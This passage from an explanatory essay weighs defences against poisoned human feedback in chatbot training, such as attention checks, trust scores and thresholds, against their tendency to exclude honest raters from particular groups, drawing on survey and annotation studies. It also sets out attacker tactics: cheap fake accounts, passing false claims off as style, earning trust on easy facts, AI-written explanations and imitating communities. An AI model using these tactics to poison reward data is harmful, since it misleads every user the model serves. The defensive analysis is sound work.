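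Standard training hides this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on the datasets favoured one answer about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. A reward model that predicted a range of scores distinguished the two kinds of pair better. A team could use such a model to avoid penalising dissent on pairs where honest people usually disagree. However, 600 false ratings against 400 honest ones would also make a factual topic look like a matter of taste.

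Some of the disagreement between raters is linked to their social groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts related to gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. They then trained separate models on equal amounts of data from different groups. Models trained on ratings from liberal, white and female participants scored 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points better on toxicity or emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservative, Black and male participants, respectively. Removing one group's ratings can therefore change how a model behaves.

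They also compared ways of handling disagreement between raters. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority verdict. Part of that gain may come from the amount of data, since there were 5,475 individual ratings of toxicity but only 1,761 answers on which to take a majority verdict.

### Who fails attention checks

Published tests of poisoning defences don't seem to report false positives by language or demographic group. The closest evidence comes from surveys, where researchers often remove people who fail an attention check, such as an instruction to choose a particular option. These checks resemble the test items that companies give to paid annotators.

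*Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* (Mede, Cologna and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in 37 languages that used two checks. The second, partway through a list of opinions, removed 24% of the people who reached it. People in Brazil, India and Türkiye often failed the checks, while those in the UK, Romania and Uruguay rarely did. Younger people, men and people with less education were also more likely to fail.

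*Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths* (Rettig and Blom, 2024) found similar differences by age, sex and education among 4,026 members of a German panel recruited by random sampling. The researchers hid an instruction in texts of different lengths, telling people to click on a logo. When the text was 58 words long, 79% of people followed the instruction, but at 347 words only 41% did. The figures imply that about 48% of people with the least education failed to follow it, compared with 34% of those with the most. Chatbot answers are often longer than 347 words, so a check that depends on reading a whole answer could exclude many people who would judge a shorter one well.

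A more lenient threshold doesn't necessarily make exclusion fairer. *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources* reports how many of 407 students at a US university failed checks in an eight-check survey.

| Checks failed | Black students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 21.2% | 10.5% |
| At least two | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| At least three | 7.1% | 0.3% |

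Raising the threshold excluded fewer people in both groups, but made the ratio between them much larger. The last row covers only nine students, so its exact ratio means little. Removing the students who failed made almost no difference to the internal consistency of the questionnaires, so by that measure the exclusions had little benefit. The study found no link between failing and age or gender, unlike the two larger surveys. Which groups are excluded more often apparently depends on the check and the people taking it, so a team would need to measure how its own check affects its own raters.

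Some of the affected groups don't appear in ordinary demographic records. In *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*, the 33 people who failed attention checks and the 919 who passed every criterion scored differently on eight of ten questionnaires, including those on anxiety, ADHD and autism. Careless answers to the questionnaires could explain part of the difference.

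Defences can also exclude a whole community at once. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset whose creators organised annotators into groups of 500, each from one country and language. Annotators had to explain their choices, and a group could leave the training phase only once reviewers had rated at least 85% of its explanations as medium or high quality. After giving annotators extra guidance, the creators removed more than 350 people who failed several checks.

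### Remedies that attackers can imitate

The most direct remedy is a separate threshold for each group. To lower the example group's false-positive rate from 15% to 5%, the team would have to make the check less strict for its members. If suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width, this would reduce the catch rate from 90% to 75%. If all 60 hostile accounts passed for members of the group, their share of the weight on the attacked topic would rise from 23% to 34%.

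Separate thresholds also require the company to know who belongs to which group. Collecting people's ethnicity or politics would create a new privacy risk, and groups are far from uniform. In the tests by Ali and colleagues, members of the same group often disagreed about toxicity. Language is easier to observe, but an attacker can have a chatbot translate every prompt. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) proposes adjusting the combined labels so that a given label is equally common across groups. This could make the results more even, but it doesn't restore the influence of people whose ratings a filter has already discarded.

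Setting a separate threshold for each topic requires no personal data. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that disagreement on a factual task is usually noise to remove, while disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences is information to keep. A team could therefore check ratings strictly on factual questions and leniently on matters of taste. Attackers could then present a false claim as a matter of taste, for example by asking for two versions of a paragraph and approving the false one for its "clearer style".

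A minimum weight guarantees that no honest person loses all influence. If the team raises the weight of flagged ratings from 0.1 to 0.3, each wrongly flagged rating counts three times as much, but the group's overall share rises only from 9.1% to 9.3%. The attackers' share on the attacked topic rises more, from 23% to 37%. They also need fewer accounts to match the weight of the 400 honest ratings. With a cap of three ratings per account and a price of $0.26 per account, this would cost about $90 instead of $174.

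The team could instead keep the group's total weight fixed. In the earlier example, where the group's share fell to 6.5%, multiplying the weights of its remaining ratings by about 1.6 would restore its share to 10%. Mede and colleagues used weights of this kind to match each country's population by age, gender and education. They had to leave out 2,388 people who had missing data or identified with a gender for which there were no population figures. A few participants, in countries such as Nigeria, received very large weights. If chatbot feedback were weighted this way, an attacker would want his accounts to be among the few that represent a large group.

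Scoring trust by subject helps raters who dissent on some subjects but are reliable on others. Suppose a doctor agrees with the comparison labels on 10 of 10 medical ratings but only 15 of 30 style ratings. With a prior of 8 agreements and 2 disagreements, the doctor's overall score is 0.66, but the medical score is 0.90. However, an attacker could earn the same 0.90 by correctly rating ten easy facts about a company, then approve a false one.

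People can also review flagged ratings from affected groups. Reviewing all 1,491 in the example would take about 124 hours at five minutes each, but a random 200 would take 17 hours and would show whether the check had a systematic problem. *The Base Rate Study*, a survey about violent extremism, used a similar procedure. When someone failed an attention check, researchers looked at the person's speed, pattern of answers and other checks before deciding whether to reject them. They rejected 42 people and kept 2,108. For chat feedback, reviewers need to know the group's language and customs, or they may repeat the check's mistakes. If reviewers ask users to explain a rating, attackers can have an AI model write a convincing explanation in any dialect.

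Finally, the company can publish false-positive rates by group. To measure them, it could pay people whose identities it has verified to use the chatbot normally, then run the check on their ratings. With 200 ratings from a group, a measured rate of 15% would have a margin of error of about five points. Publishing only the make-up of the remaining raters isn't enough, because errors can cancel out. Rettig and Blom also tested a rule that flagged anyone who spent less than 300 milliseconds per word. It wrongly flagged many well-educated people, who probably read faster, and missed many less-educated people who hadn't read the text, so the sample's mix of education looked normal. Attackers could also use published rates to choose which group to imitate, so a company might release them some months late and keep its thresholds secret.

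An attacker could also imitate a community in order to silence it, copying its typical wording in crude, obvious attacks so that the company's checks start to treat real members' ratings as suspect. Each remedy therefore needs testing with planted ratings that imitate the people it is meant to help.

### When exclusion is worth the cost

The case for excluding raters is that trusting a liar usually does more harm than doubting an honest rater. A false claim about a medicine can reach every user, including the group that the remedies are meant to protect. Filtering also worked well against the ordinary trolls in the tests by Ju and colleagues.

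Some ratings may not express a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person had given clearly different scores to the same exchange with a chatbot. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them, and they recommend excluding or down-weighting such ratings. They also found that demographic and ideological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so filtering on it might not disproportionately affect any one group. Filtering would still change the overall harm ratings, as described earlier.

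The argument against excluding raters is that a filter can push the model in one direction, just as poisoned ratings do. In the example of 55 raters against 45, the defences alone reversed the majority's preference. Researchers who see similar patterns of failure disagree about what to do. Mede and colleagues conclude that their attention checks succeeded and made data quality more even across countries. Rettig and Blom conclude that removing inattentive people would probably bias the sample, and they recommend shorter texts so that more people read them. A company could likewise ask raters to judge one paragraph instead of a whole answer.

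Which argument is stronger depends on whether the question can be settled without relying on the raters. On factual topics, an audit can identify dissenting raters who were right and restore their influence, while ignoring the others does the model little harm. Strict filtering therefore makes most sense for factual topics, especially once an audit has confirmed an attack.

Audits can't settle questions of taste, so on those questions a team should exclude people only for behaviour such as running dozens of accounts from one device, never for their opinions. This will let some patient attackers through, but most could change only the model's style, which usually does less damage than a false fact and is easier for users to notice.
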